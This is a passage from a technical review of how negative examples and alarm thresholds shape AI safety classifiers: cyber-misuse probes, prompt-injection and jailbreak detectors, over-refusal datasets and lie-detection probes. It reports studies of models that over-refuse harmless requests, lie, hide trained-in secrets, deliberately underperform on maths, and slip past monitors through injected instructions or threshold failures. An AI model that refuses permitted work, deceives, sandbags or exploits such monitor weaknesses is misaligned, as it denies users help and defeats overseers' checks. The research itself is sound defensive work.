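| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.84% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 0.2% | 16.01% |

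The selected probe flagged security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, although its training data included both. The threshold accounts for part of this by design, but the questions are also inherently hard to classify. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training examples for this task, missed the same share of short attacks as the probe and flagged about twice as many of the security questions.

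The hard-negative test sets were small. Almost all the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 149 security questions and 61 multi-turn conversations. The selected probe's 6.71% would then be 10 questions and its 11.48% would be 7 conversations. The 95% confidence intervals, about 4% to 12% and about 6% to 22%, overlap, so the probe may not really have done worse on the conversations. The 75.41% for one of the linear probes is much too high to be explained by sampling error.

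That probe and the MultiMax probe both use a maximum. In training, the linear probe averages its scores over all tokens. In use, it keeps a running average and reports the highest value, so that the rest of a long text doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. A MultiMax probe has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up each head's highest score on any token. But a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flag. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would then be flagged 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Plain averaging produces few false alarms on long texts but misses attacks. The first linear probe flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

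The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. A single odd token therefore affects the score less, while a harmful passage still raises it.

Leaving long prompts out of training doesn't always produce a false-alarm rate as high as 82.14%. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads, trained on the same data, had a rate of 7.76%. Results for probes that use a maximum also varied a lot with their random starting point, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

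### What the Gemini results leave open

The probes in the table learned from the same examples and differ only in design, so the table can't show how much the hard negatives helped. Kramár and colleagues don't report a probe trained without them in the main results or the appendices. The probe trained with hard negatives flagged fewer security questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the hard negatives helped, but the probe and Flash also differ in many other ways.

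In their closest experiment, the researchers added long prompts to the training data and kept the design fixed. They used the attention probe that had missed 87.88% of long attacks after training on short prompts. With long prompts added, it missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, up from none. False alarms fell from 10.07% to 7.04% on security questions and rose from 3.28% to 4.92% on multi-turn conversations, both small changes for test sets of this size. The new data presumably included long attacks as well as long harmless prompts, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives either. But as with Levy's stories, adding the missing kind of text to the training data removed most of the errors on that kind of text.

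Passing a probe's uncertain cases to a language model may not help people who ask security questions. Kramár and colleagues get their lowest overall error this way, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Flash flagged more of the hard negatives than the selected probe did, so it might confirm many of the probe's false alarms.

### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Developers train small guard models to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts text that tells a language model to disregard its instructions and do something else. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that many of these detectors reacted to single words such as "ignore", even in a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in one's code.

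The NotInject test set measures how often detectors wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. Researchers ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked 113 that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked them by hand. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged all but three of the sentences. ProtectAIv2, the best open detector at the time, flagged 43%.

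(Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing at 50%, but NotInject contains only harmless text, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general guard model, passed 99.71% of the sentences but caught only 28.28% of attacks.)

For their own detector, Li and Liu found the trigger words automatically. They gave a trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged had become a trigger. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using these tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detector classified correctly.

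| Training data | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets only | 75.22% | 78.53% | 70.17% |
| Plus harmless trigger-word sentences | 89.38% | 84.73% | 71.57% |
| Public datasets plus attacks in new formats | 64.31% | 81.36% | 75.95% |
| Plus attacks in new formats and harmless trigger-word sentences | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% |

The first two rows differ only in the added harmless sentences. With them, false alarms on NotInject fell from about 25% to 11%, and the detector caught slightly more attacks. The third row shows what can happen when a developer adds only positive examples. The 435 new attacks, in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, helped the detector catch more attacks but also made it flag more harmless trigger words.

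The gain on NotInject is probably somewhat inflated, because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences from similar instructions. The improvement on other harmless text is better evidence, since that text came from separate benchmarks. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, Li and Liu didn't include a control that added random harmless sentences. But the training data already contained about 61,000 harmless examples, so adding 1,000 random ones would probably have changed little.

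How the developer adds the sentences also matters. When Li and Liu trained the finished detector a little further instead of retraining it from scratch, its accuracy on NotInject rose only from 64.31% to 68.14%.

### Harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks

Users who want to get round a model's refusals often wrap a harmful request in role-play, invented rules or a long story. If only harmful training examples have this style, a guard model can learn to flag the style. *WILDGUARD* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) presented a guard model with training data designed to prevent this.

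The researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations and had a language model apply between two and seven of them to each request, whether harmful or harmless. The synthetic part of the training data contains 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless prompts in this style, so the style is almost useless for predicting the label. The forced wrong answers for deception probes provide the same kind of balance.

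The data also include about 6,000 harmless prompts in plain language. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how a writer can "plant ideas" in readers' minds, and others ask about sensitive topics for acceptable reasons. The dataset has far more harmful prompts in plain language (16,513), although other parts of it add more harmless ones.

When Han and colleagues removed all the jailbreak-style data, the F1 score on jailbreak-style test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. They removed the harmful and harmless examples together, so the result doesn't show how much the harmless ones contributed.

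The WildGuard paper placed several guard models in front of the same chat model and measured how often harmless jailbreak-style prompts got a refusal. The chat model refused none of the 250 prompts on its own, 0.4% with WildGuard, and 16.0% with the stricter version of Aegis-Guard, another guard model. WildGuard also reduced the success rate of attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%. These results are strong, but the test was probably easier for WildGuard than for the other guard models because the prompts came from a related dataset built with the same method.

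No guard model could be perfect on prompts that resemble harmful ones, because people disagree about which of them are harmful. Three annotators labelled each prompt in Han and colleagues' own test set, and they agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The training labels came partly from GPT-4, which agreed with the annotators' majority on 92% of a sample. Some of the measured false alarms on harmless look-alikes are therefore probably prompts that other annotators would have called harmful.

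### Filters and a chat model's own refusals

When a harmless question gets no answer, the user can't easily tell whether a filter blocked it or the chat model refused, but developers have to fix the two errors differently. They can adjust the threshold on a filter's score, or retrain the filter, without changing the chat model. Refusals by the chat model are learned, and there is usually no separate threshold to adjust. In the WildGuard experiment, only the filter changed, so the filters caused the additional refusals.

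*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent collection of harmless look-alikes with training data, and it was built for chat models. It contains 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, about 15,000 for training and 1,100 for testing. The researchers first extracted people, places, objects and concepts from existing harmful prompts, to keep the new prompts varied. One language model then wrote a prompt that should look dangerous but be harmless, a second judged whether it was unsafe, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several chat models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators also reviewed the test prompts.

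GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered fewer than half of the test prompts. These models are now old, and the rates don't apply to sensitive questions in general, because the dataset includes only prompts that had provoked a refusal.

A developer could use these prompts as hard negatives for a filter, but the labels may not carry over. Many of the prompts are ambiguous, and the model answers in the training data help with the safe reading and warn about the unsafe one. A filter that can only flag or pass a prompt can't do both. The selection also favours prompts that chat models refuse, which may differ from the ones a particular filter flags.

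In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests and varied only the harmless examples. One version used about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The other used 248 examples that GPT-4o made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful training requests and keeping the rest. For instance, a request to steal documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally.

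With the Alpaca examples, a version of Llama 3 refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems and 99.85% of a set of difficult harmless look-alikes. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 0.99% of the maths problems and 59.21% of the look-alikes. Attacks became somewhat more successful, rising from 1.36% to 7.95% on one benchmark. A model that refuses nearly all maths problems is an unusually poor starting point, so the gain would probably be smaller for a more carefully trained one. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss politely worded ones. Even so, the matched examples led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests with about a ninetieth of the data, much as chosen Wikipedia passages worked better than random ones in the toxicity filter.

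## Harmful cases that the negative examples teach a classifier to miss

Hard negatives lower the scores of real attacks as well as harmless look-alikes. In the malware example, adding security questions to the negatives cut the score for mentioning malware from 6 to 0.7, whether the request came from an attacker or a system administrator. If little else distinguishes an attacker's request from a security question, the classifier will probably miss the attacker's request.

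A property can count as evidence of harmlessness if it is more common among the negatives than among the positives. Suppose 60% of the encyclopedia sentences in a lie detector's negative set contain a date, compared with 6% of the lies. A date then changes a text's score by log 0.1, or about −2.3, so a lie that contains one is harder to catch. Too many hard negatives can have the same effect. If security questions make up three quarters of the negatives and 80% of them mention malware, about 60% of the negatives mention it, compared with 40% of the attacks, and a mention of malware lowers the score by about 0.4.

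The positives matter too, because the score depends on a ratio. If 60% of the lies also contained a date, dates would have no effect. A developer can therefore keep a classifier from wrongly treating a property as a sign of harmlessness by collecting harmful examples that have it or harmless examples that lack it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models can also treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe.

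### True statements that mislead

Truth probes use false statements as positives and true statements as negatives, so any sign of truth in the activations lowers the score. This should make them miss deception that uses only true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from a US court case. A witness who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but he had also held accounts of his own.

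Berger tested truth probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Berger trained one version of each probe on short true and false statements on their own, and another on the same statements as answers to questions in a chat. The test had 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a true but misleading answer. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was about the prey of African predators. Each probe received the test answers in the format it had been trained on. The table shows the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged.

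| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and answer | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Question and answer | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

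The probes trained on statements alone failed as Berger predicted, flagging lies significantly more often than misleading truths on all three models. But this is a weak test, because their input never included the question. A true sentence about African predators becomes misleading only as an answer to a question about hippopotamuses. More surprisingly, the probes flagged about half of the misleading truths. This may be because Berger wrote all of them by hand, while half of the honest answers and lies came from the same dataset as the training statements.

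The question-and-answer format is a fairer test, and the prediction held clearly only for Gemma in that format. Llama's 9-point gap was not significant at Berger's 1% level (p = 0.054), and Mistral's probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies. But Mistral's result is weak evidence because its probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary statements.

The probes may have caught so many misleading truths because these answers often don't address the question, while the true and false answers in the training data generally do. Evasive answers would then be a kind of text missing from the training data rather than a close match for the negatives, and the training data wouldn't determine their scores. A misleading truth that answers the question directly might be harder to catch.

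Berger supplied all the test answers and gave the models no reason to deceive, so the experiment can't show how the probes would score a model that is trying to mislead. In a separate experiment, Berger told the models to deceive without lying and let them choose among the three answers. After seeing two examples, Gemma chose the misleading truth for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama for 67 and Mistral for 22. Berger recommends adding misleading truths to the probes' training data, but did not test this.

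Misleading truths and omissions may be hard to detect even for probes built to find them. Zhang and colleagues built a combined detector for false claims, concealment and equivocation. It had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught only 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% false-alarm rate, compared with 56.8% for their probe for false claims alone. False claims still dominated the positive examples, so these figures don't show how well the combined detector caught concealment and equivocation.

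### Models trained to lie

A detector can also miss outright lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared prompted lies with lies that a model has been trained to tell. For the prompted lies, 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. All the detectors tended to be better at catching these lies in more capable models.

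For the second kind, the researchers trained 13 models to each keep one of seven secrets. They trained most of the secrets into two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. For example, one model assumes that every user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers asked each model about its secret, along with control questions that it should answer honestly, such as whether it knows the user's age. They kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, showed the hidden belief.

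They trained three detectors separately for each model. The first is an instruction-pair probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second reads the model's activations at its answer to "did you lie?" The third uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

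| Detector | Honest training examples | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | Short facts after an honest instruction | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Honest answers about which country a city is in | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Honest answers to science questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

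A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript, including the chain of thought, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an advantage because the researchers had removed every lie whose chain of thought didn't show the belief.

Part of the drop comes from the harmless text used to set the threshold. The researchers chose thresholds at which each of the three trained detectors would flag 1% of answers to everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. If the scores of lies and honest answers form two bell curves with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.65, so a better threshold would hardly have helped. The instruction-pair probe reached only 0.52, so a poor threshold may explain about half of its fall from 0.85. This estimate is rough because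 the published figures are medians over several models.

The rest of the drop comes from a failure to rank lies above honest answers, and the honest training examples are a plausible cause. None of them is a statement by a model about itself, while in the test both the lies and the honest answers are. A model falsely denying that it knows the user's gender sounds much like one truthfully denying that it knows the user's age. But the lies in the training data were just as unlike the test, so they could be the cause instead.

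Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt, without fine-tuning it. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so its training data probably don't prepare it for this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, although its honest examples were only about cities. Narrow honest examples therefore don't seem to be the main reason this probe did worse on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may have changed how those models represent their denials. However, the test covered only one kind of secret and one base model.

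A model trained to deny something may also not represent the denial as a lie, and then a low score would be correct. Cooney and colleagues tested this on new tasks where the secret was relevant but the question didn't mention it. The gender models acted on the hidden belief in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. The models trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. These results are good evidence that the beliefs carry over to new tasks, but they don't prove that a model represents each denial as false.

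Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes on their FIBS dataset and tested them on the same seven secrets, using one version of Qwen. Their best-performing design, which reads six layers and many tokens, had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Simpler probes that read one layer, trained on the same data, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer, so much of the gain came from the design. All other differences, including the lies, the honest examples and the test questions, together account for at most about 0.11 of the gain, and the researchers did not separate their effects.

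They also found that the conversation can greatly affect the probe's performance. With a follow-up question about truthfulness, their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model that does badly at maths. When the conversation already contained a maths question and the model's deliberately wrong answer, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The probe and its training data were the same, so the negative examples can't explain the increase. The model may represent its denial as a lie more clearly when it has just given a wrong answer on purpose.

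### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A model's lies can differ from a probe's training examples even if no one trained the model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two settings on Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed setting, the system prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged what it had done. Luikham trained probes to sort the answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The table shows the share of each class that the probes sorted correctly.

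| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

The honest examples may help explain the last row. In the instructed data, every deceptive answer follows an instruction to deceive and no honest answer does, so a probe can learn to treat the absence of that instruction as a sign of honesty. Spontaneous deception also occurs without the instruction, so such a probe could miss it. In the spontaneous data, both honest and deceptive answers follow prompts that tempt the model to deceive, so the probe can't use this cue to distinguish them.

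Luikham's results can't confirm this explanation, because the lies and the honest examples changed together. Some of the errors may also be fabrications that the probe labelled as omissions. Luikham instead suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer better because it leaves subtler traces, or because the noisier labels for spontaneous deception made the probes rely less on features of one setting. A probe that only separated honest from deceptive answers transferred much better from the instructed setting. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. This was the best result among several choices of tokens, so it may somewhat overstate the probe's performance.

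*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of detector. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie in the data. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking without fine-tuning. The lies came from open models themselves, so off-policy training data can't fully explain the poor transfer.

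Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A detector trained on flattery, for example, may learn to recognise agreement with the user. It would then treat disagreement as evidence of honesty and could miss a lie that contradicts the user. Consistent with this, training on denials of one ability helped detectors on chess problems where the model pretended to play badly, while training on factual lies did not help them on role-play. But a second check changed about a quarter of the labels, so some apparent misses may not have been lies.

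### The price of hard negatives

A developer who adds hard negatives wants fewer false alarms and may accept more misses to get them. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this trade-off in chat models they trained to resist attacks. They studied the models' own refusals, not a separate classifier, but the harmless examples play a role similar to a classifier's negative examples.

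They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 attack prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes, but not always, led to a harmful response, which left 2,388 for Llama 3 8B. They trained one version of the model on the harder half of these prompts and another on a random half, always using safe responses the model itself had written. They then trained both versions again with an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attacks mixed in. The attack prompts and their order stayed the same, so the added harmless prompts account for the difference. The ranges in the table cover two test sets.

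| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Attacks that succeeded | Attack-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

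Adding the harmless prompts cut refusals of attack-like harmless requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised the attack success rate by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points. On a smaller, 3B model, refusals fell from 90–94% to 52–72%, and the attack success rate rose by 2.3 to 5.9 points. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attack-like prompts are real attacks (an invented share). With the added prompts, the 8B model trained on the hardest attacks would answer about 310 more harmless requests, and about 3 more attacks would succeed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attack could do.

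On another benchmark, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on random attacks plus harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% against the original model. The mixed versions still refused far more harmless prompts than the original did. Gupta and colleagues didn't mix the attacks with plain harmless prompts, so their results can't show how much of the improvement depends on the attack-like phrasing.

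Hard negatives don't always increase misses. Li and Liu's prompt-injection detector caught slightly more attacks after they added harmless sentences with trigger words to its training data. The effect of hard negatives on the miss rates of Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes is unknown. Hard negatives should cause few more misses if attacks differ from them in ways the classifier can learn, and many more if the difference is mainly in intentions that can't be inferred from the text.

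A developer who checks only the overall miss rate can easily overlook these missed attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks closely resemble the new hard negatives, and the classifier now misses 60% of those attacks instead of 10%. The overall miss rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points. The developer has to test those attacks separately to find the problem.

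## Harmless examples used to set the alarm threshold

How many attacks a classifier misses also depends on its threshold, and developers usually choose the threshold using harmless examples alone. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, points out that harmless traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, while new attacks are hard to list or label in advance. To get a false positive rate of 1%, a developer takes these steps:

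1. Collect harmless examples that played no part in training.
2. Run the finished classifier on all of them and sort the scores.
3. Choose the score that only 1% of the examples exceed. With 1,000 examples, this is about the tenth-highest score.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new input scores higher than that.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives the exact version. With n harmless examples and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

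k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For n = 1,000 and α = 1%, k is 991, so nine of the examples score above the threshold. A new harmless input could take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, ten of which are above the threshold. If every place is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

This argument works for any classifier, even a useless one, but it requires new harmless inputs to resemble the examples closely enough that every place is equally likely. If users send a different kind of harmless text, the false positive rate could be anything.

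The 1% is also an average over all the sets of examples a developer might have drawn, and a small set can be unlucky. Berlin gives a rule for the number of examples needed to estimate a false positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value. The estimate has a standard error of about √(p/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Setting 2√(p/n) equal to r × p gives

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

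An estimate within 50% of the true value requires 1,600 harmless examples for a rate of 1%, 16,000 for 0.1% and 32,000 for 0.05%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a target of 1%. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

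### Thresholds set on unrepresentative text

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) measured what happens when the harmless examples are unrepresentative. The researchers tested five detectors of jailbreak prompts on four chat models. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts written by real users, from the ToxicChat dataset. The table below shows the results for a linear probe. The last column shows what the probe caught when the researchers set the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts instead.

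| Chat model | Harmless user prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly threshold made the probe look better at catching attacks than it would be at the intended false positive rate. This may be partly because 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training examples also came from Dolly. The researchers set the threshold on different Dolly prompts, but the probe had already learned to give that kind of text low scores. The training overlap can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that only measures how unusual the wording is, and isn't trained on harmless examples, flagged 12% to 17% of the user prompts. The researchers also checked that the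 small number of Dolly prompts didn't explain the gap for another detector, MTK.

A small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. With the threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK on Llama 2 had a false positive rate of 5.4% and caught 11.4% of one family of attacks. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, it would have caught all of them. The AUROC for this family was 0.942, which does not show how sharply detection depends on the threshold.

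Even examples from the same benchmark may not be similar enough. Gao studied monitors for an agent that reads tool results, some of which contain injected instructions. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set the monitors' thresholds, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of harmless cases. On 75 other harmless cases with different user tasks, the two main monitors that used activations raised false alarms 18.7% and 20.0% of the time. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or more would have a probability of only 0.17% if the two sets of cases were alike.

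Gao counted a case as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts (up to ten) triggered the monitor. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, as it does with the number of turns in an agent's run, so Gao set the threshold using the highest score from each case. A developer who wants to limit false alarms per conversation can likewise use the highest score from each harmless conversation.

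### When harm is rare

Even when a threshold gives exactly the intended false positive rate, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them. A 1% false positive rate on the 999,900 harmless requests produces 9,999 false alarms.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
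| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

where recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. The table keeps recall at 90% in every row, which is generous, because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. (A later section gives the false-alarm rates of deployed classifiers.)

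*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this problem to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders in computer networks, but it still surprises people who build detectors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later attributed to the rarity of real attacks.

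Tests of AI monitors often hide how many false alarms a monitor would raise for each attack it catches, because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Where a test set mixed harmful and harmless examples, between 16% and 86% were harmful, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

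That precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of hard negatives (harmless sessions that look like attacks), precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. They had chosen a threshold that caught 80% of attacks in training. If it also caught 80% in the test, these figures correspond to false positive rates of about 40% and 12%. To estimate the number of false alarms, a developer therefore needs to know both how rare attacks are and how many of the harmless sessions look like attacks.

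### When attacks and harmless documents get the same scores

Moving a threshold can only help if attacks tend to score higher than harmless text. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless prompts would exceed it. The prompts all came from one dataset and were the kind a user might type directly.

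Biswas then tested the detectors on indirect attacks, where the attacker hides an instruction in a document that the language model will read. In 150 of these attacks, the instruction made the model do something other than its task, such as answer in code or in another language. The harmless examples were 778 documents of the same kind without an added instruction.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed, original threshold | Attacks missed, threshold re-set on documents | AUROC |
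|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 0.585 |

(On 60 other indirect attacks, which inserted scams or misinformation, the detectors missed 65%, 22% and 90% with the original thresholds.)

ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents at 40 times the intended rate and still missed most attacks. Biswas reset its threshold using those documents, which is the best a developer could do without changing the detector. So many harmless documents scored very high that the threshold rose almost to the maximum of 1. The detector then caught one of the 150 attacks.

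No other threshold would have worked well. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also flags every harmless document that scores as high as those attacks. If attacks and harmless documents had identical score distributions, the detector would flag the same share of both at every threshold, so a 1% false positive rate would mean catching 1% of attacks. The detector's AUROC of 0.424 is close to the 0.5 that identical distributions would give, and it means that a harmless document scored higher than an attack more often than not. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC only to 0.576, and rescaling them wouldn't help because it leaves their order unchanged.

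To repair such a detector, the developer has to change what it learns. In one experiment on ProtectAI-v2, Biswas surrounded the same harmless-sounding instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary text or meaningless padding. The average score was 0.007 in the ordinary text and 0.600 in the padding. Ordinary prose may have been so common among the detector's negative examples that the detector learned to treat it as evidence of harmlessness, although the experiment can't establish the cause.

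Biswas contrasts these detectors with a general language model, Qwen2.5 7B, which read each document and judged whether it contained an injection. Its AUROC on the same attacks was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them with a threshold set on direct prompts. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, which was so strict for documents that it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, but the threshold is probably only part of the problem. If the scores for attacks and for harmless documents form bell curves with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC would still miss about two thirds of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so a better threshold would help but would not make it reliable.

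Hard negatives are a poor choice for setting a general threshold. When Biswas set ProtectAI-v2's threshold on NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, the detector missed 95% of direct attacks, up from 55% at its original threshold. The harmless sentences scored so high that the new threshold was above the scores of nearly all the attacks. This supports Google DeepMind's decision to leave hard negatives out of the data for its cyber-misuse threshold, although doing so causes more false alarms on security questions.

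### Updates to the underlying model

A threshold can also go wrong when the users stay the same but the developer updates the language model, because the update changes the activations that a probe takes as input. Shire and Kim measured this effect on probes for harmful prompts in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026). They trained each probe on one public model, set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate, then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

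The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. Among 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. Yet the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and this was the largest AUROC change in any of the cases.

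The false positive rate fell in one case, between two successive chat versions of Mistral 7B. The probe flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts on the newer version, but it also caught only 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. The AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed that the probe caught about half as many harmful prompts.

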